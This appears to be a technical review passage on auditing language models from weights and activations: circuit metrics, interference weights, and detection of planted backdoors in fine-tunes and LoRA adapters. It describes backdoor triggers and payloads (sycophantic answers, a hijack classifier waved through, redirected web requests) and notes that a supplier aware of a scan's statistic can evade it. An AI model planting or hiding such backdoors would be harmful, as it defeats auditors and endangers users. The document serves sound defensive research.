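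Definitions of a circuit often include an intervention. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) defines a circuit as a small set of components or connections that recovers much of the model's performance on a task when preserved under a specified intervention. A circuit inferred from weights is therefore a hypothesis until someone tests it. Even then, as *Circuit Condensation* (2026) notes, several different circuits may describe the same behaviour.

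### Multiplying weights

Because later components read what earlier ones add to the residual stream, researchers can calculate how strongly one component feeds another directly. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the result a virtual weight. Between two feed-forward units it is

V = w_in · w_out,

where w_out is the vector that the earlier unit writes when its activation is 1, and w_in holds the weights with which the later unit reads the stream. For two whole layers, the matrix product W_in W_out gives the virtual weight for every pair of units at once.

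Suppose the stream has two dimensions. Unit A writes (2, 1), unit B reads with weights (1, 3), and unit C reads with weights (1, −2). The virtual weight from A to B is 2·1 + 1·3 = 5, and from A to C it is 2·1 − 1·2 = 0. If A's activation is 0.4, it adds 2 to B's input and nothing to C's, although A could still affect C through another component.

The arbitrary choice of coordinates that made ordinary cosines unreliable doesn't affect virtual weights, because a change of coordinates alters the writing and reading vectors in ways that cancel. But the rescaling described earlier does affect them, and rescaling B by a factor of 100 can raise the virtual weight from 5 to 500.

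A large virtual weight may also have no effect on a particular input. If B is a ReLU unit and its other inputs add up to −6, A's contribution of 2 leaves the total at −4, so B outputs zero with or without A. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) describes another case, in which the weights read only directions perpendicular to the current activations, so they receive no input.

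### A two-layer model read from its weights

Elhage and colleagues had an early success with a small transformer with two layers of attention heads and no feed-forward units. An attention head computes a query at the current token, and a key and a value at that token and each earlier one. It attends to tokens whose keys match the query and carries their values to the current position. An earlier head can therefore influence a later one through the later head's queries, keys or values.

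To measure the connection through keys, they computed

‖W_QK W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖),

where W_OV is the product of the earlier head's output and value matrices, and W_QK combines the later head's query and key matrices. They then subtracted the score expected for random matrices of the same shape. This requires only the weights.

The scores showed one strong pattern, in which several second-layer heads used keys built by a single first-layer head that attended to the previous token. This helped explain what the second-layer heads did. If "Mr Patel" appeared earlier and the text reaches "Mr" again, such a head finds the token that followed the earlier "Mr" and raises the probability of "Patel". Elhage and colleagues called these induction heads and observed the same behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens.

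The scores computed from the weights were low for connections through values, and Elhage and colleagues checked this with an ablation. When they removed the part of the computation that passed through the values of two heads in sequence, the loss changed little, as expected from the low scores.

They later found a bug in the code that computed the scores. The corrected scores showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The ablation couldn't have revealed this connection because it held attention patterns fixed and so tested only connections through values.

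### Scoring a circuit by intervention

Researchers now have a standard way to test circuits on larger models. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for methods that locate mechanisms, keep a proposed circuit intact and replace everything outside it with activations from a different prompt. They measure

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty)),

where m is the model's preference for the right answer over the answer to the other prompt, and the empty circuit has every component replaced. If m is 5 for the full model, −3 for the empty circuit and 3 for the proposed one, faithfulness is 6/8, or 0.75.

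After a method ranks all the connections, Mueller and colleagues test circuits that keep from 0.1% to 100% of them. The area under the resulting curve is the circuit performance ratio (CPR). The area between the curve and 1 is the circuit-model distance (CMD), for which 0 is best. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) suggests using CMD to explain the full algorithm behind a behaviour, including an undesirable one, so CMD suits an audit better than CPR.

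Information flow routes, one of the methods in MIB, is close to static geometry. It includes a connection if the vector one component writes is very similar to the next component's input. On a small model trained to contain a known circuit, it ranked a true connection above a false one 71% of the time, the same as EAP-IG-inputs, the strongest gradient method overall. EAP (edge attribution patching) applies attribution patching to connections, and the IG version averages gradients over several steps between the two activations.

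On ordinary language models, similarity did much worse. Its CMD (lower is better) on Llama 3.1 8B was 0.22 for arithmetic, compared with 0.75 for random circuits and 0.00 for EAP-IG-inputs. But on a task about choosing the right name, it scored 0.83, while random circuits scored 0.74. It did worse than random circuits in 3 of 11 combinations of model and task.

### What Circuit Fingerprints measures

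Saurez, Sengar and Har (2026) had more success in *Circuit Fingerprints* with a method that also uses the direction of the answer. They hypothesize that a model given only the word "Paris" uses the same components that would produce "Paris" as an answer.

The method first runs "Paris" and "Rome" through the model separately. It takes the difference between their last-layer activations, scaled to length 1, as the target direction t. It also records how the two words' queries, keys and values differ at each head.

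Next, it runs "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is", and records the change Δo in each component's output between the two prompts. The component's direct score is

S = Δo · (Wᵀt),

where W is the matrix through which the component writes to the residual stream. If t = (0.6, 0.8), a head whose contribution to the stream changes by (5, 0) scores 3, and one whose contribution changes by (4, −3) scores 0. Saurez and colleagues say that working in the component's own space, before it writes to the stream, avoids noise. But Δo · (Wᵀt) equals (WΔo) · t, so the dot product is the same in either space.

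A component can also matter because a later head reads from it. For head j's keys, the method takes the difference between the two answers' keys and uses the key matrix to turn it into a direction d in the residual stream. The share of the signal that comes from an earlier component i is

R = (Δoᵢ · d) / (Δr · d),

where Δoᵢ is now the change that component i writes to the stream and Δr is the change in the whole stream at that layer. The shares of all earlier components add up to 1. The same calculation gives shares for queries and values.

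The method recomputes every head with all eight combinations of the two prompts' queries, keys and values to decide how much weight to give each of the three. It then works backwards from the last layer, adding to each component's score the importance it gains through later components.

Saurez and colleagues describe this as circuit discovery "without gradients or causal intervention". But the step with eight combinations is activation patching within a single head, though it measures only that head's output, not the model's answer. The auditor needs the weights, permission to run the model on four inputs for each pair of answers, and the recorded activations. The auditor must also know which two answers to contrast, so the method can't find a behaviour that nobody suspects.

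### How its circuits compare

The standard tasks were identifying the indirect object (completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary"), making a verb agree with its subject, and answering multiple-choice questions. The table gives the CMD for each, where lower is better:

| Model | Names: fingerprints | Names: EAP-IG | Verbs: fingerprints | Verbs: EAP-IG | Multiple choice: fingerprints | Multiple choice: EAP-IG |
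|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| OPT 1.3B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

EAP-IG beat the fingerprint method in all 11 comparisons, though often by little. Against plain EAP, the fingerprint method won once, tied three times and lost seven. Gradient-based methods have improved since EAP-IG. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) reports that a newer one, RelP, had the best CMD on three of five MIB tasks for Llama 3.1.

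These circuits were tested by intervention, since CMD requires replacing everything outside the circuit. The geometric ranking therefore predicted which sets of connections were nearly enough to reproduce the model's preference. This doesn't show that each connection in the set matters, or that the model would fail without the set.

Saurez and colleagues didn't report scores for random circuits. Random circuits scored about 0.7 in MIB, which suggests that the fingerprint circuits are far better than chance, but scores from the two papers aren't directly comparable. EAP scored 0.05 on the name task in Qwen in one paper and up to 0.18 in the other. The fingerprint paper also lists a CMD of 0.00 and a CPR of 1.50 for EAP-IG on the same task. A CPR of 1.50 implies a CMD of at least 0.5, so at least one of those entries must be wrong.

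A separate test on 100 name prompts pushed the heads selected by the method from the right answer's direction towards the wrong one's. This cut the probability of the right answer to 0.014, compared with 0.0 for activation patching. The result shows that the directions can control the answer, but without a comparison against randomly chosen heads, it is only weak evidence that the method chose the right heads.

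Steering 25 heads in Llama 3.2 1B towards an emotion also gave mixed results. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in 69.8% of steered responses, compared with 53.1% when the researchers just asked the model for it. But for anger, the rate fell from 55.1% to 24.5%.

It is also unclear how much the answer tokens contribute. Subtracting the row for "Rome" from the row for "Paris" in the model's output matrix already gives a direction that favours "Paris" over "Rome". Saurez and colleagues didn't test whether scoring components against that direction would work just as well.

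### Why unused connections can be large

Circuit Fingerprints uses activations from prompts on which the model performs the task. An auditor with only the virtual weights cannot tell which connections the task uses, and many of the largest connections may be side effects of how the model stores its features.

Models often represent more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition. Suppose a model has two dimensions and must pass five features through unchanged. The ideal virtual weights would be 1 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features. But two dimensions have room for only two perpendicular directions, so the model may space the five features evenly around a circle, 72° apart. The virtual weight is then cos 72° ≈ 0.31 between neighbours and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 between non-neighbours.

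Two features can be unrelated and still have a connection of −0.81 between them, which an auditor could mistake for one feature suppressing the other. If only one feature is active at a time, a ReLU removes the negative values and a small negative bias removes the 0.31s, so the unwanted connections do no harm.

In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) found this five-sided arrangement in one of their small models. They call the unwanted connections interference weights. They also trained two copies of another toy model, with 100 features in 20 dimensions, from different random starts. The useful weights were clearly positive in both copies, but the interference weights in one copy were unrelated to those in the other. An auditor can rarely retrain a supplier's model to make this comparison.

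Olah and colleagues also built a harder case with 128 features in 16 dimensions, where useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so no size cutoff could separate them. The researchers describe these results as very preliminary.

### "IN" and "utions"

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) then looked for interference in a model trained on real text. Their transformer has one layer, 4,096 possible tokens and a residual stream of only 256 dimensions. They replaced its feed-forward units with the features of a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts a layer's output from its input. They then multiplied out the matrices, turning the model's 2.9 million weights into about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores.

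The model correctly completes "ACETYLCHOLIN" with "E". But the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" directly to the output scores promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. An auditor reading the weights would rank this connection first.

Turner and colleagues used two measures to separate such weights from useful ones. Effectiveness estimates how much removing a weight w would change the model's predictions, as a KL divergence. For a weight that promotes an output token, it is

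½ · w² · average of s² p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the source and p is the probability of the promoted token. With s = 1, a weight of 4 to a token with a probability of 0.0001 scores 0.0008, while a weight of 2 to a token with a probability of 0.2 scores 0.32. The smaller weight is 400 times as effective because the model was already considering its token.

Helpfulness is the average rise in loss when the weight is ablated. For a weight to an output token, the change at one position is

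log(1 − p(1 − e^(−sw))) + sw (the last term only if that token really comes next).

Since "utions" never comes right after "IN", the last term never applies. The first term is negative for any positive weight, so removing this weight can only lower the training loss. The weight's effectiveness was also about a thousandth that of the most effective weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues sorted by effectiveness instead of size, "T" came first and "E" second.

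### How well size predicted usefulness

Across the weights from "IN" to the output, size was only weakly related to helpfulness. Elsewhere in the model, one feature that responds to Chinese text had its largest weights to the beginnings of Chinese characters, and those weights were helpful. Another feature responds mainly to the ends of French and other European words, but its largest weights were to Arabic script and were ineffective or harmful.

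A feature for line breaks in computer code shows how other paths can make weights misleading. Its largest positive inputs came directly from the token's position in the text, but a second path, through attention, carried nearly the opposite signal and almost cancelled them. The most helpful weights into this feature were negative ones from spaces and similar tokens, which stopped it from activating in the wrong place.

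Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 1,111 virtual weights, using a billion tokens of text. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each group the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. Moderately effective weights were a mix of helpful and harmful.

They also removed weights in order, starting with the least effective. From a starting loss of 3.38, removing 70% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights first raised the loss more at every level. Effectiveness was therefore a much better guide than size for choosing which weights to remove, except among the negative weights from features to output tokens, where size did better.

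In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had a positive average helpfulness, but many of the estimates were too uncertain to distinguish from zero. A typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others. The combined effect of the helpful weights was about 13 times that of the harmful ones, and 2.4% of all weights would account for 90% of the helpful effect. That is still about eight million connections in a model with 2.9 million weights.

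The features may be part of the problem, since several transcoder features respond to more than one concept. Turner and colleagues suspect that a better way of dividing up the model would leave fewer connections to explain. The effect of removing many weights at once also needn't equal the sum of their individual effects. The researchers don't expect either measure to scale easily to the largest models.

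### What activation records add

A large virtual weight is better evidence that the model uses a connection if the source feature is often active at times when the target could matter, and no other path cancels its contribution. An auditor can't check the first condition from the weights alone. Turner and colleagues note that many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together.

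With recorded activations, an auditor can discount such pairs by multiplying the virtual weight V by the source's average activity when the target is active:

V · average of (source activity, counted only where the target is active).

If V is 5 and the source has an activity of 0.4 on a tenth of tokens, always with the target active, the result is 0.2. If the two are never active together, it is 0. For weights to output tokens, the auditor can also calculate effectiveness and helpfulness from a run of the unaltered model, because the formulas use only the source's activity, the output probabilities and the correct next token.

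Counting joint activity fails for inhibition. If one feature always prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so the formula gives 0 even though the connection affects the target. Turner and colleagues avoided this by recalculating whether the target would have been active without the weight. To do this, the auditor needs each target's total input and activation threshold as well as a table of which features were active.

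The results also depend on the choice of text. If a supplier has planted a connection that responds only to a secret phrase, its source is never active on ordinary text, so every measure here would class it as unused, along with millions of harmless interference weights. Olah and colleagues think safety work can probably ignore interference weights, but say they aren't fully convinced. An auditor looking for hidden behaviour has more reason for doubt, because filtering out everything that ordinary text doesn't use could remove the planted connection.

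## Hidden triggers read from fine-tuned weights

Activations recorded on ordinary text can miss a connection planted to respond to a secret phrase, but the weight change that created the connection is present whether or not the phrase appears. In small language models, a static measurement of this change has identified part of the secret phrase with no hint of what to look for. This is the strongest evidence that geometry can detect a hidden behaviour, although an intervention showed that the behaviour doesn't depend on the weights that reveal it.

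A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone builds into a model, usually by adding examples of it to the training data. The trigger is the input that switches it on, such as a phrase, and the payload is what the model then does. Trial and error is unlikely to find a trigger, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion three-token phrases.

### A score for every token

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. Many of the questions included a wrong suggestion, such as "I think the answer is Quito" in a question about Peru. The backdoored models answered correctly unless the question began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:", in which case they agreed with the user.

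The auditor in this test has the suspect model's weights and the trusted base model, and makes six clean fine-tunes of the base model for comparison. The auditor runs the base model but never runs the suspect model.

The auditor first computes a weight difference for each matrix, ΔW = W_suspect − W_clean, where W_clean comes from one of the clean fine-tunes rather than the base model. This removes some of the changes that any fine-tuning would make.

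The auditor then needs the vector that each layer normally receives for each token. To get it, they run the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token, and average the layer's inputs. If x(k) is this average for token k, the token's raw score is

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖ over the matrices scanned together.

The score measures how much the layer's response to that token differs between the two models. Khilar scanned only matrices that read from the residual stream, in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Each token has ten scores, one for the attention matrices and one for the feed-forward matrices in each of these layers.

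### Why the raw scores fail

When Khilar scored all tokens in two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.78. Fine-tuning tends to change some directions in a given base model more than others, whatever the training data, and tokens that lie along those directions always score highly. A high raw score is therefore weak evidence of a backdoor.

Khilar's solution is to ask whether a token's score is high compared with its usual score. The auditor takes the other five clean fine-tunes, forms all ten pairs, and computes every token's raw score for each pair. If μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of those ten scores, the standardised score is

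z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k).

Khilar also sets a minimum for s(k), so that a token with an unusually small spread can't come first by accident.

This can reverse a ranking. Suppose, for illustration, that ΔW multiplies the first coordinate by 0.1 and the second by 0.5. Token A, with input (1, 0), gets a raw score of 0.1, and token B, with input (0, 1), gets 0.5. But if A's scores between clean models average 0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.01, its z is 5. If B's average 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z is 0.2.

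Khilar tested three triggers with both the standardised and raw scores. The standardised score identified a trigger token in all three cases, while the raw score identified none. The clean fine-tunes didn't have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model.

The auditor keeps each token's highest z across the ten scores. The answer is the top token that consists of at least three letters, because punctuation and word fragments would otherwise crowd the top of the list.

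### What the scan found

The model's tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", " ledger" and a colon. The scan ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The scan doesn't return the whole phrase, so an auditor would still have to run the suspect model on likely completions to confirm the backdoor.

The scan identified a trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counts. Eight were versions of SmolLM2-360M, covering four triggers with two training runs each, and six were versions of GPT-2-medium, covering two triggers with three runs each. Khilar fixed the scoring formula before inventing any of these triggers, but chose which layers to scan when the GPT-2 triggers were already in use. The scan also succeeded on six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which Khilar left out of the count because that model learned the task poorly.

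The test included decoys, which are phrases that share a word with the trigger but lead to honest answers, such as "Basalt ledger:" and "Quartz tally:". Decoys make the test harder in one way, but they also make it easier by repeating words from the trigger. "Ledger" appears in the trigger and two decoys, so it was in 37.5% of the training prompts, while "Basalt" was in 12.5%. A method that just found the most common unusual word would also return part of the trigger.

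Khilar's development tests suggest that frequency explains much, but not all, of the signal. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", Khilar compared several models with the base model using raw scores. The word "protocol" ranked 18,686th in a clean fine-tune, 107th in an "honest twin" of the backdoored model, and 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models. Seeing the phrases in training therefore accounted for most of the rise in rank, and the backdoor accounted for the rest. In another test, Khilar switched to a "prefix-aware" reference model, and the scan recovered four of six triggers instead of all six. Both misses were decoy words.

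An auditor can also use the highest z across the vocabulary as an alarm, with a threshold taken from clean models. This flagged every backdoored model, but it also flagged two of six clean models because Khilar had trained them at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical size removed both false alarms. This correction matters because an auditor seldom knows how a supplier trained a model. However, six clean models are too few to measure a false-alarm rate.

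All these results come from one synthetic task and one payload, in models with at most half a billion parameters. The trigger appeared in an eighth of the training prompts, which is a large share. Khilar also froze the table that turns tokens into vectors, so it is unclear how the scan would perform if training could change that table. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the raw score ranked a trigger word between 370th and 666th. Khilar did not run the standardised version at that size.

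### The backdoor survived without the weights that revealed it

Khilar reset every scanned weight to its base-model value to test whether the scan had found the mechanism. The backdoor still worked on 97% of triggered prompts. The scan correctly identified the input that mattered, but an auditor who reported those weights as the location of the backdoor would have been wrong.

The scanned weights may still contribute. Khilar found that no block of four neighbouring layers was necessary for the backdoor. Resetting layers from the bottom up disabled it only after 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending on the model. The early layers therefore seem to contain redundant copies of whatever recognises the phrase, much as the model could do without any one of the six neurons behind "an".

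The trace can also remain after the backdoor stops working. In one Qwen model, further training had destroyed the backdoor completely, yet the scan still ranked a trigger token first. A positive scan is evidence that someone trained the model on a special phrase, but the auditor has to run the model to learn whether the phrase still has any effect.

Khilar confirmed that the recovered token matters as an input. Across six triggers, deleting it from the prompt cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to an average of 5%. Editing the weights so that they no longer responded to the token's direction cut the rate to 10%. In a larger set of models, the same edit with a random token cut the rate to 65%, so some of the edit's effect was not specific to the trigger.

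### Classifiers for adapters

Many people who fine-tune a model share only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that users add to the base model. The most common kind, LoRA, stores the change to a weight matrix as the product of two thin matrices, ΔW = BA. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the full difference has about 16.8 million numbers, while a LoRA adapter of rank 16 stores about 131,000. An auditor who downloads an adapter therefore has the weight difference without subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned ones.

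Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, trained a classifier on such adapters. They expected a backdoor to concentrate the update in a few directions. To measure this they used singular values, which give the strength of an update along each of its main directions. If σ₁ is the largest, the concentration is

E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ).

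Singular values of 8, 1 and 1 give E = 0.8, while 4, 3 and 3 give 0.4. The researchers computed E and four other statistics for each of the four attention matrices in one layer, for a total of 20 numbers per adapter.

A separate classifier was trained for each of three base models with two to three billion parameters, using 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters. Each classifier then sorted 50 new clean adapters and 50 new backdoored ones without a mistake. But the new backdoors used the same two kinds of trigger as the training examples, so the test shows only that the classifiers can recognise new examples of those two kinds. An auditor also needs a new set of labelled adapters for each base model, whereas Khilar's method needs no examples of backdoors.

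The classifier returns a label but does not identify the trigger. In Llama, the researchers could sometimes read the payload from the update's strongest direction. When 5% of the training data was poisoned, a form of "HACK" usually appeared near the top of the list of words this direction promoted. At 1%, it was almost always missing from the top 20.

The overall size of the update was a poor guide to whether an adapter was backdoored. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found an average AUC of only 0.57 to 0.61 using the update's norm alone. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For image models, *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reports that the average norms of clean and poisoned networks overlapped so much that detection was at chance.

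### Larger models hide the signal

A different norm statistic worked on one small model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to recognise prompts that try to hijack an AI system. Some had a backdoor that made them label any prompt harmless if it began with a certain technical citation. Lelle computed the norm of the update to each matrix, adjusted it for the matrix's dimensions, and took the standard deviation across all 196 matrices. This statistic perfectly separated the 30 backdoored adapters from the 4 clean ones.

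On the 7-billion-parameter version, the AUC fell from 1.00 to about 0.65. None of the 19 statistics that Lelle tried exceeded 0.70. The backdoors worked at least as well as before, so the drop wasn't due to a weaker attack.

Lelle traced the problem to the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training data. A backdoor shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the small model, but by about a quarter of it in the large one. In the large model, two clean adapters with different seeds could therefore differ more than a clean and a backdoored adapter with the same seed.

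Thresholds didn't carry over between adapter sizes either. A threshold set on rank-16 adapters caught no backdoors at rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at rank 32. A behavioural test, which ran the adapters on a set of unusual opening phrases, still worked with its old threshold on a 7-billion-parameter model. But Lelle's set included phrases similar to the real trigger, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't be sure of including any.

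*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion. It covers a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It found that weight analysis worked best on smaller models for which the auditor had reference models, and was much less effective on large ones. Methods that run the model and search for the trigger arguably did better, especially on larger models.

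Lelle also tested whether the matrices that changed most were the ones that mattered. Each feed-forward layer in these models has two input matrices, "gate" and "up", and an output matrix, "down". Backdoor training increased the norm of the gate updates by 2.9% and the down updates by 1.9%, compared with 0.4% for the attention value matrices. Lelle then patched activations from a clean adapter into a backdoored one, four layers at a time, on 30 triggered prompts:

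| Output replaced | Growth in update norm | Lowest success rate of the backdoor (73% without patching) |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | 2.9% | 10% |
| Down | 1.9% | 3% |
| Attention values | 0.4% | 47% |

The norms correctly ranked the feed-forward layers above the attention values. Lelle concludes that they ranked the matrices within the feed-forward layers wrongly, because replacing the down output did more damage. That conclusion is less secure, because the down matrix produces the layer's final output, so replacing its output also removes anything the gate matrix contributed. The effect would be larger even if all the important changes were in the gate. The two lowest rates also correspond to only three and one of 30 prompts.

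### A language model that found nothing in 48 adapters

A simpler reason a scan can fail on adapters is that it examines weights the adapter never changes. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M to write code for web requests. When the trigger was present, backdoored versions wrote requests to an address ending in ".invalid" instead of ".test".

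Bulut's method turns the weight change into a one-page list of the tokens it affects most. Half of the page comes from the main directions of change in every layer. For the other half, the method feeds individual tokens from six example answers to the last feed-forward layer, before and after fine-tuning, and lists the words that the new version promotes more. One row might show that "test" now promotes "invalid", which didn't happen in any of 22 clean fine-tunes. GPT-6 Astra then read the page, with a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do, and judged whether the fine-tuned model did anything else that could affect security.

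When fine-tuning had changed all the layers, the reader flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and 7 of 320 clean ones. It described the change of address correctly in all 40 cases. To check that the reader was using the evidence, Bulut removed the rows that showed the change, and the reader then flagged none of the 47. When Bulut removed the same number of other rows instead, it flagged 41. These removals don't test the model's own reasoning, because Bulut didn't alter any of the weights on the page to see how the model's behaviour changed.

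The reader found none of the 48 backdoored adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the half of the page about the last feed-forward layer was empty. The word "invalid" appeared in the other half for only seven adapters, and the reader didn't flag those either. The same reader caught 41 of the 48 when given a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, so the backdoors were working.

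Bulut's page can show only the payload, and Khilar's scan shows only part of the trigger. An auditor could use both on a full fine-tune, but nobody has tested the combination. Both methods need the original model, as did computing trait directions from weights.

### How much a clean scan is worth

An auditor can check an alarm from Khilar's scan by putting the recovered word into prompts. There is no equivalent check for a clean result, because it would mean trying every possible phrase. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how often the scan misses backdoors. If p is the chance of a backdoor before the scan, m the share of backdoored models that the scan misses and f the share of clean models that it wrongly flags, then

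P(backdoor | clean scan) = p·m / (p·m + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier's model has a backdoor. With the miss rates and false-alarm rates from these experiments, a clean result would change that estimate as follows:

| Scan | Backdoored models missed | Chance of a backdoor after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| Bulut's page, full fine-tunes | 7 of 47 | 1.7% |
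| Lelle's best norm statistic, 7B adapters | 10 of 19 | 5.5% |
| Bulut's page, adapters | 48 of 48 | 10% |

In the last row, the scan passes every adapter, clean or backdoored, so a pass is no evidence that an adapter is clean. The auditor would see the same verdict as in the first row, and can tell the two cases apart only by testing the scan on backdoored models of the same size and type as the one under review.

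Small samples add further uncertainty. Khilar's scan succeeded in all 14 cases, but at the usual 95% confidence level, that result is still compatible with missing nearly one in five backdoors of the same kind.

Miss rates also apply only to the kind of backdoor tested. Bulut's reader caught 14 of 16 models that redirected requests to an address the page wasn't designed for. It caught only 6 of 15 that sent an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the address. When another AI model proposed harmful rules for the test, the reader caught 2 of 16. A clean result should therefore lower an auditor's suspicion of a redirect far more than of backdoors in general.

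A malicious supplier who knows the statistic Khilar's scan uses can defeat the scan without weakening the backdoor. Neither Bulut nor Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues tested their methods against such an attacker.

Some constructed backdoors are provably undetectable from the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed this for auditors with limited computing power, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) showed it even for auditors with unlimited power. The second proof covers networks that meet certain mathematical conditions, including a fixed random first layer, and ordinary language models don't meet them. The proof rules out a scan that works on every network, but it doesn't show that a typical fine-tuned model could hide a backdoor this well.

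Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves a more hopeful result for backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned training data. Any trigger rule that is easy to install this way can also be learned, because a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and get a model that recognises the trigger too.

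The scan has little in common with this theorem, although Khilar presents it as a practical instance. Kaneko's defender starts with many examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and doesn't need to read the suspect model's weights. Kaneko also treats reconstructing a trigger and detecting a backdoor as separate problems. An auditor whose scan finds no trigger has no triggered examples to learn from, and so can't use the theorem to check the result.

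## What weight and activation access adds to querying a model

Khilar's scan is meant for an auditor who never runs the suspect model. Most auditors can at least send a model inputs and read its outputs, so they need to know what weights or activations would add to that. In small networks with few inputs, the weights have added almost nothing. In large language models, activations have helped detect lies, but detectors built on them did much worse on new kinds of lies.

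### Reading 17,253 weights

In November 2026, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues reported in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can read and edit the weights of neural networks directly. They put the 17,253 weights of a small game-playing network into a prompt, gave Astra no tools, and asked which game the network played. Astra correctly answered Breakout with 99% confidence, and it named the right game for all four networks tested. In another experiment, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model that often gets stuck repeating itself, and the model's score on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

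These results came from different methods, as Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, pointed out. Astra identified the games from the raw numbers alone, but for Qwen it wrote Python programs and could run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, found that the Qwen edit amounts to steering. If a layer writes W·a to the residual stream, adding v·uᵀ to W makes it write

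W·a + (u·a)v,

which is the original output plus a push along v whose strength depends on the activations a. Astra had computed the direction from short texts with and without repetition, so it relied on running the model.

Other models can also identify the games. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) gave three of the same prompts to a much smaller model, which named Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout after 46 to 65 minutes each. But the prompts labelled each input by its role, such as "agent" or "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) plotted the norm of the first-layer weights for each square of the game board as a heat map. For Breakout, the squares with large "agent" weights form a line along the bottom, where the paddle moves, so this simple static measurement gives most of the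 answer.

Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, removed such labels. Claude Opus 5.5 received all the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 weights each. It recognised networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, but gave the same answer for all three networks trained on pictures of fast food. Ahmed then reordered the outputs of a CIFAR-10 network. Claude correctly grouped the four vehicle outputs but misidentified the classes because it assumed their usual order. After Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence. Most of these tests were single runs, but they suggest that Claude combined real patterns in the weights with guesses about familiar datasets.

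Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, cite re-runs of the game experiment in which shuffling the weights reduced accuracy to chance, so the models did use the weights in that case. They also cite a criticism by Singh, who found that reading raw weights helped little in predicting an edit's effect. An auditor who wants to know that effect would still have to make the edit and run the model.

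### Changing the input instead of the internals

An auditor who changes an input and compares the outputs is also running a causal experiment. If they change only "he" to "she" in a medical question and the advice changes, they can say that the word caused the change for that question. But they can't say which layer or attention head was responsible. Two models that compute the same function in different ways give identical answers to every query, so only access to their internals can distinguish them.

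An internal intervention can show that a component affects the output, but some interventions, such as zero ablation, may create activations that never occur in normal use. Queries are therefore a more direct way to test behaviour, such as whether a model gives women worse advice. If an auditor could try every possible input, the weights would tell them nothing more about the model's behaviour. Weights and activations can help with questions about behaviour when the auditor can't run enough queries or doesn't know which inputs to try.

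### Clinical networks with a planted relationship

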